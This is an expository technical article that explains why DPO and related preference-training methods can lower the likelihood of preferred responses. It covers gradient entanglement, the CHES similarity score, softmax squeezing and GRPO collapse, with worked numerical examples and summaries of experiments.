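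The KL argument predicts a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses to the extent that the reference model already fits them, but it would predict the same for any other loss that changes the model. The in-sample result predicts a fall at one possible optimum but doesn't show that training moves towards it.

In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M run, the log-likelihood fell by 11.90 for preferred responses and 26.35 for rejected ones. This is equivalent to raising the preferred log-likelihood and lowering the rejected one by 7.2 each, as independent updates would, and then lowering both by 19.1. The first step accounts for the whole increase in the margin. The second has no effect on the loss, so its cause must lie in how the network responds when one update changes both probabilities at once.

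## When the two responses look alike to the model

The model uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities of both responses, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response also changes that of the preferred one. When both probabilities depend on the parameters in similar ways, this side effect can lower the preferred response's probability by more than its own part of the gradient raises it.

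### One training step

Let g+ be the gradient of log π(y+ | x), and g− the gradient of log π(y− | x). Each has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. A DPO step on this pair changes the parameters by

C · (g+ − g−)

where C is the learning rate times the weight β(1 − σ(β · m)). If the step is small, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with this change in the parameters. The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the inner product of a vector g with itself is its squared length, ‖g‖². This gives

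change in log π(y+ | x) ≈ C · (‖g+‖² − g+ · g−)

change in log π(y− | x) ≈ C · (g+ · g− − ‖g−‖²)

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives these formulas and calls the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other's gradient. The preferred response loses probability when g+ · g− is larger than ‖g+‖².

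If a model has only two parameters, with g+ = (1, 0), g− = (2, 1) and C = 1, the step changes the parameters by (−1, −1). The log-probability of the preferred response changes by 1 · (−1) + 0 · (−1) = −1, and that of the rejected response by 2 · (−1) + 1 · (−1) = −3, so the margin grows by 2. Increasing the first parameter would raise both log-probabilities, but it would raise the rejected response's twice as much, so the step decreases that parameter.

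The change in the margin is C · ‖g+ − g−‖², which can't be negative. That leaves three possible outcomes:

| Size of g+ · g− | Example | Change for y+ | Change for y− |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below both squared lengths | g+ = (1, 0), g− = (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| above ‖g+‖², below ‖g−‖² | g+ = (1, 0), g− = (2, 1) | −1 | −3 |
| above ‖g−‖², below ‖g+‖² | g+ = (2, 1), g− = (1, 0) | +3 | +1 |

Similarity can make the preferred response less likely only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. If both gradients have the same length, their inner product can't exceed ‖g+‖², however closely they align. More precisely, the cosine of the angle between the gradients must exceed ‖g+‖ / ‖g−‖. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient is often longer.

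They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on the TL;DR summaries, without first doing SFT on those summaries. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses tended to fall. The KL argument from Rafailov's team assumes that the reference model already fits the preferred responses, so it gives little reason to expect this fall.

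The formulas are approximations for one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair. Real training averages gradients over many pairs, and common optimisers rescale the update for each parameter.

### Responses that differ in one token

According to an early explanation by Pal and colleagues, the two gradients are so similar because the two responses often consist of nearly the same text. *Smaug*, their paper reporting the fall in likelihood, measures this by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Yuan and colleagues restate the argument token by token, for two responses of equal length that differ at one position.

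Before that position, both responses have the same tokens in the same context. Their gradients are identical and cancel, so nothing changes.

At the first position where the two responses differ, the context is still the same. If the model gives the preferred token probability p+ and the rejected token p−, the DPO step raises the log-probability of the preferred token in proportion to 1 − p+ + p−, which is never negative.

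After that position, both responses have the same tokens again, but their contexts differ by one token. Suppose each later token is more likely after the preferred beginning than after the rejected one, and every alternative to it is less likely. The less likely copy of a token has the larger gradient, so the push down on the rejected copy outweighs the push up on the preferred copy, and the token becomes less likely in both responses.

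To put numbers on this, let the two differing tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The preferred one gains 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, in units of the step size. Let a later token have a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the rejected one, with a single alternative taking up the rest. The net push on the logits of the token and its alternative is (0.6 − 0.9, 0.4 − 0.1) = (−0.3, 0.3), and the log-probability of the token in the preferred response changes by

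0.1 · (−0.3) + (−0.1) · 0.3 = −0.06

Fourteen such tokens lose 0.84, which is more than the differing token gains. A longer shared ending makes the fall larger.

The calculation assumes that the same update applies to the logits in both contexts, as if they shared all their parameters. It also assumes that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the preferred beginning than after the rejected one. If the ending is more probable after the rejected beginning, the signs reverse and the shared tokens gain probability. SFT on the preferred responses makes the second assumption more plausible, because it trains the model to continue the preferred beginnings.

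Yuan and colleagues tested the argument by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response named the correct sentiment and the rejected response named the opposite one. When the responses were one word, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. Adding "sentiment" after the label in both responses made the preferred response less likely, and the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement" lowered its likelihood further. The cosine between the two gradients was mostly negative for one-word responses. It was positive when the responses shared an ending, and larger when that ending was longer.

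The order of these results fits the argument, but their size does not fit the formula. In both versions with an ending, g+ · g− stayed below ‖g+‖², so the preferred response should have gained probability. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition covers only one pair at a time. Every pair in this dataset had the same ending, so the updates for all the other tweets also affected the probability of that ending.

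### Training on a single word

The edit-distance argument applies only when the two responses share text, and several other early explanations also relied on complications of ordinary training. Razin and colleagues removed as many of these complications as they could by training on one prompt with one-token responses.

The prompts asked the model whether it would say a given statement. In the main version, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B first went through one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, with answers such as Yes, Sure, No and Never. Each DPO run then took 100 steps on a single prompt, with β = 0.1. The team did ten runs per setting and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step, to exclude unstable training. They repeated everything with models that had skipped SFT. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two points in a run, averaged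 over runs:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | With SFT first | Without SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

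The preferred response's likelihood can therefore fall even with a single training example, no shared text and no SFT. Limited capacity, which Tajwar's team suggested as a cause, isn't necessary either, since a model with 8 billion parameters should have no trouble fitting one example. All these factors could still make the fall worse. The effect also isn't specific to DPO's loss, since IPO, a related method that pulls the margin towards a fixed target, lowered the preferred token's probability too, although by less in most settings.

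The most dramatic drop in the table, from Llama-3-8B being trained to prefer Yes over No, is less serious than it looks because almost all the probability that Yes lost went to other spellings of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. The drop is also measured from 0.99, which Yes reached only after training had begun. Its probability rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so it must have started at 0.47 or less.

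In four of the six settings with SFT, including both with Gemma-2B, the preferred token was more likely after the 100 steps than before them. Its probability either fell and then recovered, or rose and then lost only part of the gain. Comparing the model before and after training would show no displacement in these settings. The most extreme reversal was in Llama-3-8B without SFT, where the probability of "Sure" rose, fell to almost zero while that of " certain" increased by 0.93, and then returned to nearly one.

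Sometimes the probability went to a word with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, Yes gained probability in all eight runs the team kept, by an average of 0.40 within five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved on to " no". Gemma-2B without SFT behaved similarly, with Yes gaining an average of 0.40 in seven of ten runs. The evidence from the other settings is weaker. For example, when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Sure over Yes, No, Never and Maybe were each among the words that gained the most probability in only one of five runs.

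### Where the step moves the model

Razin and colleagues attribute these results to the geometry of the model's last layer. A transformer turns the prompt, plus any response text so far, into a hidden embedding h, a vector with a few thousand entries in models of this size. Each token z in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector W_z with the same number of entries. The token's logit is the inner product W_z · h.

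In a real model, h depends on the parameters of all the earlier layers. The analysis treats h as a free parameter that training can update directly, to keep the mathematics tractable. Theorists have used the same simplification, known as the unconstrained features model, to study other aspects of deep learning.

Take a pair of one-token responses, and let W+ and W− be their unembedding vectors. The gradient of log π(y+ | x) minus that of log π(y− | x) has an entry of +1 for the preferred token's logit, −1 for the rejected token's and 0 for all others. In units of the step size, a DPO step therefore does two things:

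- It adds h to W+ and subtracts h from W−. This changes the preferred token's log-probability by ‖h‖² · (1 − p+ + p−), which is never negative.
- It moves h by W+ − W−. This changes the logit of every token z in the vocabulary by W_z · (W+ − W−).

Only the change in the hidden state h can lower the preferred token's probability. The probability falls if this change raises the preferred token's logit by less than it raises the probability-weighted average logit, and the resulting loss outweighs the gain from the change in the unembedding vectors.

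A made-up example shows how preferring No over Never can help Yes. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for No, (2, 1) for Never and (−1, 0) for Yes, so that a larger first entry means a stronger negation. The step moves h by (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1), away from Never. Suppose the model starts with the probabilities below, which make the average logit change −0.6:

| Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
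| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Never | 0.1 | −3 | −2.4 |
| Yes | 0.3 | +1 | +1.6 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as it should. But "Never" is the stronger negation, so moving away from it makes the model less negative in general, which makes "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely. These numbers leave out the change in the unembedding vectors, which raises the likelihood of "No".

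The theorem by Razin and colleagues expresses the same calculation through two quantities. The first is W+ · W−, which measures how similar the two tokens are. The second is how much the other likely tokens align with W+ − W−. The preferred token's log-probability falls faster (or rises more slowly) when either quantity is larger. Another theorem shows that this alignment determines which of the other tokens gain most.

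The direction W+ − W− can be mostly perpendicular to W+, the preferred token's vector. Razin and colleagues split the direction into a part along W+ and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was longer in all six of their settings. For Gemma-2B with No preferred over Never, its length was 3.14, against 0.16 for the part along W+. This explains how unrelated or opposite words can gain probability, but it doesn't predict that they will. For Llama-3-8B with Yes preferred over No, the tokens that gained the most probability were other spellings of Yes, even though the perpendicular part was longer.

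The analysis also explains why training on one-word responses sometimes works as intended. If h is frozen and only the unembedding vectors change, the preferred token cannot lose probability. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model that initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens. Razin and colleagues prove it without that condition and use it to argue against the squeezing effect, a competing explanation that Ren and Sutherland derived from the softmax function.

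### A similarity score for longer responses

For longer responses, the model computes a new hidden embedding before each token. Let h_k be the embedding before token k, and let e_k be the model's prediction error there, a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, minus the predicted probabilities. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the unembedding vectors combines e_k and h_k at every position. The part of g+ · g− that comes from these parameters is

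Σ (e_k of y+ · e_j of y−) · (h_k of y+ · h_j of y−)

where the sum runs over every combination of a position k in the preferred response and a position j in the rejected one. Replacing y− with y+ gives the corresponding part of ‖g+‖². The preferred response therefore tends to lose probability if the two responses have similar hidden embeddings at positions where their prediction errors are also similar.

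The products of prediction errors lie between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of them were positive on average, across three models and two datasets. They set all of them to one, which leaves only the hidden embeddings. If H+ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response and H− is the same sum for the rejected response, the result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

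CHES = H+ · H− − ‖H+‖²

This is the gradient condition with H+ and H− in place of g+ and g−. With H+ = (1, 0) and H− = (2, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the preferred response. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

The CHES score follows only roughly from the theorem. It sets all the products to one, which ignores their size and the fact that almost a third of them were not positive. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, the prediction error is close to zero, so the position should hardly count, but the CHES score weights it the same as any other.

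The free-embedding assumption is a further simplification because it lets the two responses interact only through the unembedding vectors and the embedding of their shared prompt. In a real transformer, they share every layer. The unembedding vectors make up less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama-3-8B, so the theory leaves out most of the places where the two gradients could overlap. The score's usefulness therefore has to be tested experimentally.

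### Does the score predict the fall?

Razin and colleagues tested CHES on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs each: one from the lowest scores, one from the highest and three from points in between. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset for one epoch and measured the average change in the log-probability of that subset's preferred responses. They repeated the experiment with two other rankings, one by edit distance and one by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings.

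Without exception, the higher a subset's CHES scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the subsets with low scores they gained probability. The other two rankings had almost no predictive value. In nearly all of their subsets, the preferred responses became more likely, and the few falls were small. The team found the same pattern on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences, and with IPO instead of DPO.

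Edit distance may fail here because the argument behind it covers pairs that are identical except for a small change. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair come from different models, which rarely write almost the same text, so even the closest pairs may be too different for the argument to apply. The test doesn't contradict the result of Pal's team for nearly identical pairs, but it shows that edit distance can't explain the fall in likelihood in general.

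Other models wrote the responses in all five CHES subsets, yet the preferred responses gained probability in some subsets and lost it in others. The use of off-policy data therefore can't explain why the subsets differed.

A high CHES score doesn't always mean that two responses are similar in content. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one in pairs with high scores, and often shorter in pairs with low scores. One of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs was a tutorial on braiding hair, with 268 tokens in the preferred response and 564 in the rejected one. One of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs was a recipe for crab bisque, with 508 tokens in the preferred response and 16 in the rejected one.

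The reason is that the hidden embeddings of current models nearly all point in broadly the same direction. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive. If all inner products had the same value c, the score would be

CHES = c · n+ · (n− − n+)

where n+ and n− are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. The score would then depend on length alone, and would be positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. That gives about +79,000c for the braiding tutorial and −250,000c for the bisque.

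Length could affect whether the preferred response loses probability. This happens only if the rejected response's gradient has the larger norm, and longer responses tend to have gradients with larger norms because they sum more terms. The experiment didn't include a ranking by length, so it doesn't show how much of the score's success comes from similarity in content. Ranking by the difference in token counts might have worked nearly as well.

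Razin and colleagues also define a version of the score that averages each response's hidden embeddings instead of summing them, which removes most of the influence of length. They applied it to responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written to unsafe requests. Pairs in which both responses refused or both complied tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. This is better evidence that hidden embeddings capture similarity in content.

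A score that predicts which pairs lower the likelihood of preferred responses doesn't necessarily identify pairs that are bad for the model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), removing high-scoring pairs from UltraFeedback led to worse results than plain DPO.

### Interference between training examples

So far, each pair has affected only its own responses. In a full dataset, updates for one prompt also change the answers to others. Razin and colleagues analyse this for one-token responses. A second pair, with prompt x′, preferred token z+ and rejected token z−, changes log π(y+ | x) in proportion to

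a · (h of x · h of x′)

The factor a is the difference π(z− | x) − π(z+ | x) plus a term that is 1 if y+ is also the preferred token for x′, −1 if it is the rejected token, and 0 if it is neither. The inner product of the two embeddings was positive for every prompt the team examined, so the sign of a determined whether the second pair helped or hurt.

The value of a can be negative because the two pairs contradict each other, but it can also be negative when they have no tokens in common. For example, if the model gives z+ a probability of 0.3 and z− a probability of 0.1 after prompt x, then a = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Training the model to produce z+ in response to x′ also raises the probability of z+ in response to x, at the expense of y+. This helps explain why Tajwar's team saw a larger fall with more training examples.

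*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related experiment with full responses that GPT-4o wrote. One DPO step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly affected unrelated responses. But responses similar in meaning to the pair also became more likely. The paper suggests that such effects on other responses could lower the likelihood of preferred responses when a model trains on many pairs together.

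Similar responses also cause trouble in reinforcement learning, where the model writes all the responses itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, then raises the likelihood of those with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that lowering the likelihood of incorrect responses can leave correct ones barely more likely than before, or even less likely.

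*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives an example from a model that answers questions using a search engine. Two of its attempts at a question differed only in the final answer, "North Queensland Cowboys" in one and "North Queensland" in the other. Only the full name counted as correct. GRPO gives a single reward to the whole attempt, so it pushed down nearly the same tokens in the incorrect attempt that it pushed up in the correct one. In a second example from the same model, the two attempts were much less alike. The incorrect one was longer and began with a long passage of tokens to which the model gave low probability, and these tokens produced large negative gradients.

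## What softmax does when an unlikely response is pushed down

During DPO, even responses that are unrelated to both responses in a training pair often lose probability. Similarity between the preferred and rejected responses can't readily explain this. Ren and Sutherland offer an explanation for off-policy data, where the rejected response is often one the model would almost never write. When a training step pushes down an option that already has very little probability, softmax also takes probability from nearly all the other options and gives it to the most likely one. They call this the squeezing effect.

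Some later papers use the term "squeezing effect" for something else. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for the fall in the probability of preferred responses. But squeezing is only one proposed cause of that fall, and either can occur without the other. If the preferred response is already the most likely option, squeezing makes it more likely. In the one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, preferred tokens lost probability even though squeezing in a single step cancels out there.

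### One update in three factors

Ren and Sutherland start from a general question: how does a training step in one context change the model's predictions in another? A context here is a prompt plus any response tokens so far. Let u be the context of the update and o the context under observation. For a small step with learning rate η, the changes in the log-probabilities of all tokens in context o are approximately

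−η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

Reading from right to left follows the update from the loss to the new predictions:

- G(u) is the prediction error in the context of the update, taken here as the predicted probabilities minus the target.
- K(o, u) determines how much of a push on the logits in context u carries over to the logits in context o. It comes from the inner products of the logits' gradients in the two contexts, so it is large when the network processes them in similar ways.
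- A(o) turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, because a token gains only if its logit rises by more than this average.

For example, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the network processes the two images similarly and K is large. The same step hardly affects images that look nothing like a 4.

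The gradient for a response is the sum of the contributions from all its token positions. DPO uses one such sum for the preferred response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one, both multiplied by the usual weight β(1 − σ(β · m)).

The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly for the digits. For language models, K takes too much computation to calculate, so they tracked a lower bound on its size. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work, Ren (2025) also cautions that most of the analysis uses only the size of K, although K is a matrix and can also redirect a push from one token to another.

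### A negative step on the logits

To isolate the role of softmax, Ren and Sutherland keep the hidden embedding h fixed and train only the unembedding vectors. They first consider only the negative gradient on a single token. A step of size s then lowers the rejected token's logit by s · (1 − p−) and raises every other token's logit by s · p_i, where p− and p_i are the tokens' current probabilities.

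The size s is the learning rate times ‖h‖², and in DPO also times the weight on the pair. A token becomes less likely under softmax if its own logit falls or if the sum in the denominator grows, so the update also raises the logits of the other tokens. Raising the logit of the most likely token increases that sum fastest, so that logit rises the most.

Take four options with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, and a step of size 1 that pushes down the last:

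| Option | Before | Change in logit | After | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.897 | +12% |
| B | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.056 | −44% |
| C | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.044 | −45% |
| D (rejected) | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.004 | −81% |

B and C lose almost half their probability even though their logits go up, because A's logit goes up much more. A gains 0.097, but D had only 0.02 to lose and supplies 0.016 of this. The rest comes from B and C, which the update didn't target.

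Now let D start at 0.40, with A, B and C in the same proportions to each other as before:

| Option | Before | Change in logit | After | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.490 | +0.490 | 0.704 | +44% |
| B | 0.061 | +0.061 | 0.057 | −6% |
| C | 0.049 | +0.049 | 0.045 | −8% |
| D (rejected) | 0.400 | −0.600 | 0.193 | −52% |

This time D supplies 0.207 of the 0.214 that A gains, and B and C lose little.

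A step of size 1 is large, so it is worth checking what happens in the limit of small steps. The log-probability of any option other than the rejected one then changes by

s · (p_i − T), where T = (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_V²) − p−

T is the average change in logits that A(o) subtracts, divided by s. Only options with a probability above T gain. In the first example, T is 0.637, so A gains and both B and C lose. In the second, T is only 0.006, so all three gain. B's 6% loss in the second table therefore comes from the large step, and at s = 0.1 B gains 0.4%. When the rejected option is unlikely, B loses about 5% even at s = 0.1.

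### Guarantees and trends

Ren and Sutherland prove two results for any negative step of this kind, whatever its size. The rejected token always loses probability, since its logit is the only one that falls. The most likely of the other tokens always gains, since no other logit rises by more.

They also describe three trends, which usually hold but have no guarantee:

- Likely options tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, so the rich get richer.
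- Squeezing is stronger when the model's distribution is more peaked, with most of the probability on a few options.
- Squeezing is stronger when the rejected option is less likely.

For small steps, all of this follows from T. T is larger when the distribution is peaked, because the sum of squares is larger, and when p− is small, because less is subtracted from that sum. If the distribution is flat, T is zero, and all options except the one pushed down gain equally.

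In a test of these rules on a simple classifier with 50 options, the starting distribution was first flat, and pushing down option 42 spread its probability evenly over the rest. With a starting distribution that favoured options 5 to 11, pushing down option 11, the most likely, moved probability to options 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down option 42 instead, which now had a probability of about 0.00001, raised the probability of option 11 a lot and lowered all the others, including options 6, 9 and 10.

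Mouiche and Bahi reproduced these cases and agree that the effect comes from softmax itself, not from anything specific to language models. But they describe the update on a very unlikely option as effectively frozen, with a maximum change of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Squeezing can still be strong when the change is this small, because if one option already has nearly all the probability, the others can lose most of theirs while little probability moves in total. The log-probability of a whole response depends on these relative losses. If a token's probability drops from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the response's log-probability falls by 2.3, even though only 0.00009 of probability has moved.

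### When both responses share a context

Whenever DPO pushes down a rejected response, it also pushes up a preferred one. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same context, the terms that contain probabilities cancel. As in the one-token analysis, this leaves a push of +s on the preferred token's logit, −s on the rejected token's and none on the others.

If B is the preferred option in the first example and s = 1, B's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.235, while A's falls from 0.80 to 0.690. No squeezing occurs, even though the rejected option starts out as unlikely as before.

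Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which they credit to Razin's team. One-step squeezing therefore can't explain the losses in the one-token experiments.

Most real responses have many tokens, and the contexts in two responses soon differ. Ren gives the example of one response that starts with "I think" and another that starts with "I don't believe". The model predicts "think" and "don't" in the same context, after "I", so the cancellation still applies there. From the next token on, each response has its own context. In a pair of 200-token responses from two different models, the exact cancellation might cover only the first few positions.

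Different contexts allow squeezing but make it less obvious how squeezing could harm the preferred response. After the responses diverge, the negative gradient acts in contexts that contain the beginning of the rejected response, and these contexts never occur in the preferred response. The gradient can therefore change the preferred response's probability only through K, which links the two sets of contexts because they share features and parameters.

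The two guarantees don't cover this indirect effect. Suppose the negative step from the first example carries over at half strength to a context in the preferred response, where the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05. Their logits change by +0.40, +0.05, +0.04 and −0.49. A rises from 0.10 to 0.139 because the push favours the token that was most likely where the update took place. B falls from 0.80 to 0.784, although it is the most likely token in this context. If the preferred response continues with B, the response loses a little probability.

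The positive gradient also carries over, but in the opposite direction, lowering the logits of tokens that are likely along the preferred response. If the model tends to predict the same tokens along both responses, much of the squeezing also cancels across contexts. How much remains depends on how K differs between contexts. Ren and Sutherland say the effect can become more complicated when both gradients and the sequence of tokens are considered, and they leave a detailed analysis to future work.

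### How small effects could add up

In his thesis, Ren addresses this problem by considering many updates instead of one. He distinguishes three influences on a preferred response. Its own positive gradient pushes it up strongly. The negative gradient on the rejected response to the same prompt pushes it down, usually less strongly. The negative gradients on rejected responses to other prompts also push it down. Each of these has only a weak effect, but with 5,000 pairs there are 4,999 of them, and Ren argues that their squeezing adds up. The squeezing also grows during training, because the rejected responses become less likely, and pushing down a less likely response squeezes the others more.

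This only happens if the negative gradients add up and the positive ones don't. Ren summarises this as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." There are many good ways to continue a text, so positive gradients raise different tokens in different examples and tend to flatten the model's predictions. Negative gradients also act on many different tokens, but each one moves probability towards whatever is already most likely.

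He tested this with a tiny model that predicts each token only from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed random features. He drew the tokens in both the positive and negative training sequences uniformly at random. The predictions became flatter with positive gradients alone, but clearly more peaked with positive and negative gradients of equal strength.

That result shows that paired gradients can concentrate probability, but it doesn't establish that squeezing is the reason. In this model, a context is the preceding token, so the same 16 contexts appear about equally often in the positive and negative sequences. The softmax terms should therefore largely cancel, leaving random pushes up on some tokens and down on others. These pushes drive the logits apart and make a distribution more peaked even without squeezing. When training uses only positive sequences, each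 step counteracts this by lowering the logits of tokens that have become likely, but pairing the gradients removes that correction.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the one-step experiment hardly affected unrelated responses. This is compatible with Ren's account, which requires only tiny effects on such responses, provided that thousands of these effects go in the same direction. But one step isn't enough to distinguish his account from the explanation the paper suggests, which is interference between responses with similar meanings.

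### Tracking many kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland tested their account by following a wide range of responses through training. They drew 5,000 pairs at random from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback and used them to train Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared a set of probe responses and recorded the average log-probability of each type every 25 updates. The types included:

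- the preferred and rejected responses themselves
- versions of both that ChatGPT had reworded, keeping either the meaning or the format
- preferred responses to other prompts, from the training set and the test set
- an unrelated English sentence, such as one about a purple cat dancing under the stars
- the words of the preferred response in random order.

During SFT, the preferred response kept gaining probability, and so did preferred responses to other training prompts, even when the team scored them as answers to the wrong prompt. Reworded versions gained probability at first and then declined. The scrambled text declined from the start.

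During DPO, every type of response tracked ended up less likely, although in several runs the preferred response became slightly more likely at first. The relative speeds of these declines match what the decomposition predicts. The preferred response declined more slowly than its reworded versions, which get no direct push upwards, and the rejected response declined faster than its reworded versions. Reworded preferred responses also declined more slowly than reworded rejected ones, although the model trained on neither.

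The most informative result of the experiment is that unrelated and scrambled text lost probability much faster during DPO than during SFT with the same learning rate, even though it bears little resemblance to either response in the pair. The preferred response's gain readily explains this decline in SFT, but in DPO the preferred response also became less likely, so the probability must have moved to other responses.

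To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the preceding tokens at each position in the preferred response, then recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For comparison, the log-probability of the preferred response itself had risen from −130 to −90 during SFT.

The sum measures how concentrated the model's predictions are along the preferred response. They describe it as the log-probability of a response chosen by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. But the model would not generate this sequence on its own, because each choice follows the tokens of the preferred response instead of the model's own earlier choices. Ren notes in the thesis that the result need not be grammatical. The top choices can also change from one measurement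 to the next, so the sum does not track the likelihood of any fixed text. If the preferred responses had 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top choice would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53.

As probability concentrates on the model's top choice at each position, the preferred response's next token gains probability if it is that top choice and loses probability if the model favours a different token. A response written by another model may contain many tokens that lose probability this way.

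Other results suggest that the model's predictions become more concentrated in general. Ren reports that the top choices also gained probability when they followed random words instead of the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland cite an older machine translation study in which shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] made the model's distribution more peaked. The shift gives below-average outputs a negative reward, which introduces negative gradients.

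However, a rise in the likelihood of the top choices doesn't by itself show squeezing, because anything that sharpens the model's predictions would produce it. The top choices also became more likely during SFT, though more slowly. A stronger test is to change the conditions that should make squeezing worse. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one or ten epochs of SFT and compared the one-epoch and ten-epoch runs. More SFT made the model's distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, and the likelihood of all the tracked responses then fell faster during DPO.

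The KL argument from Rafailov's team also predicts a faster decline for the preferred response, since longer SFT leaves less room for improvement. That argument doesn't cover unrelated text, so the faster decline there favours squeezing. But extra SFT changes more about a model than how peaked its distribution is. Another experiment changed the probability of the rejected responses more directly, by including them in SFT. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly during DPO, and the top choices gained less.

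### The link to repetition

When a model's predictions become too concentrated, it can get stuck repeating itself. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, another repetition is often the most likely continuation. If the model gives each token of the loop a probability of 0.90, it has a 12% chance of continuing the loop for 20 more tokens. At 0.99, the chance is 82%.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing causes such loops after DPO, and they show two examples from their models. In one, the model repeatedly thanks the user for "using me". In the other, it gives advice on exercising the calves, then asks a long series of questions that begin with "What if it makes you". The summarisation model from the original DPO paper that kept writing "when" is a more extreme case.

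There is little evidence for this link. Ren and Sutherland generated 1,000 responses from each model and removed the repetitive ones before comparing quality. They give no exact counts, but they say that slightly fewer than 1,000 remained, so severe repetition must have been fairly rare. They also say that it was less common in the model with weaker squeezing. Concentration isn't necessarily harmful either. If the model's top choices are good, giving them more probability could improve its responses.

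### Later theory and tests

The squeezing argument relies on a fixed embedding and a single softmax. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* develops a more general theory based on the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes in different directions). It attributes the squeezing effect to prediction errors that grow rapidly along the directions of highest curvature when the gradient is negative.

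In ordinary training with learning rate η, each step multiplies the error along a direction with curvature λ by about 1 − ηλ, so the error shrinks. Reversing the sign of the gradient changes the factor to about 1 + ηλ, so the error grows. Over 50 steps, it grows by a factor of 1.6 if ηλ is 0.01 and by a factor of 117 if ηλ is 0.1. Small differences in curvature can therefore greatly change where errors accumulate. The paper uses this analysis to motivate an optimiser that penalises high curvature.

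In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the three-factor decomposition to vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. They blame "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already gives almost no probability. DPO's weight is meant to shrink updates for pairs the model separates well, but they argue that it shrinks them too little when the predicted chance that the preferred response wins is between 80% and 99%.

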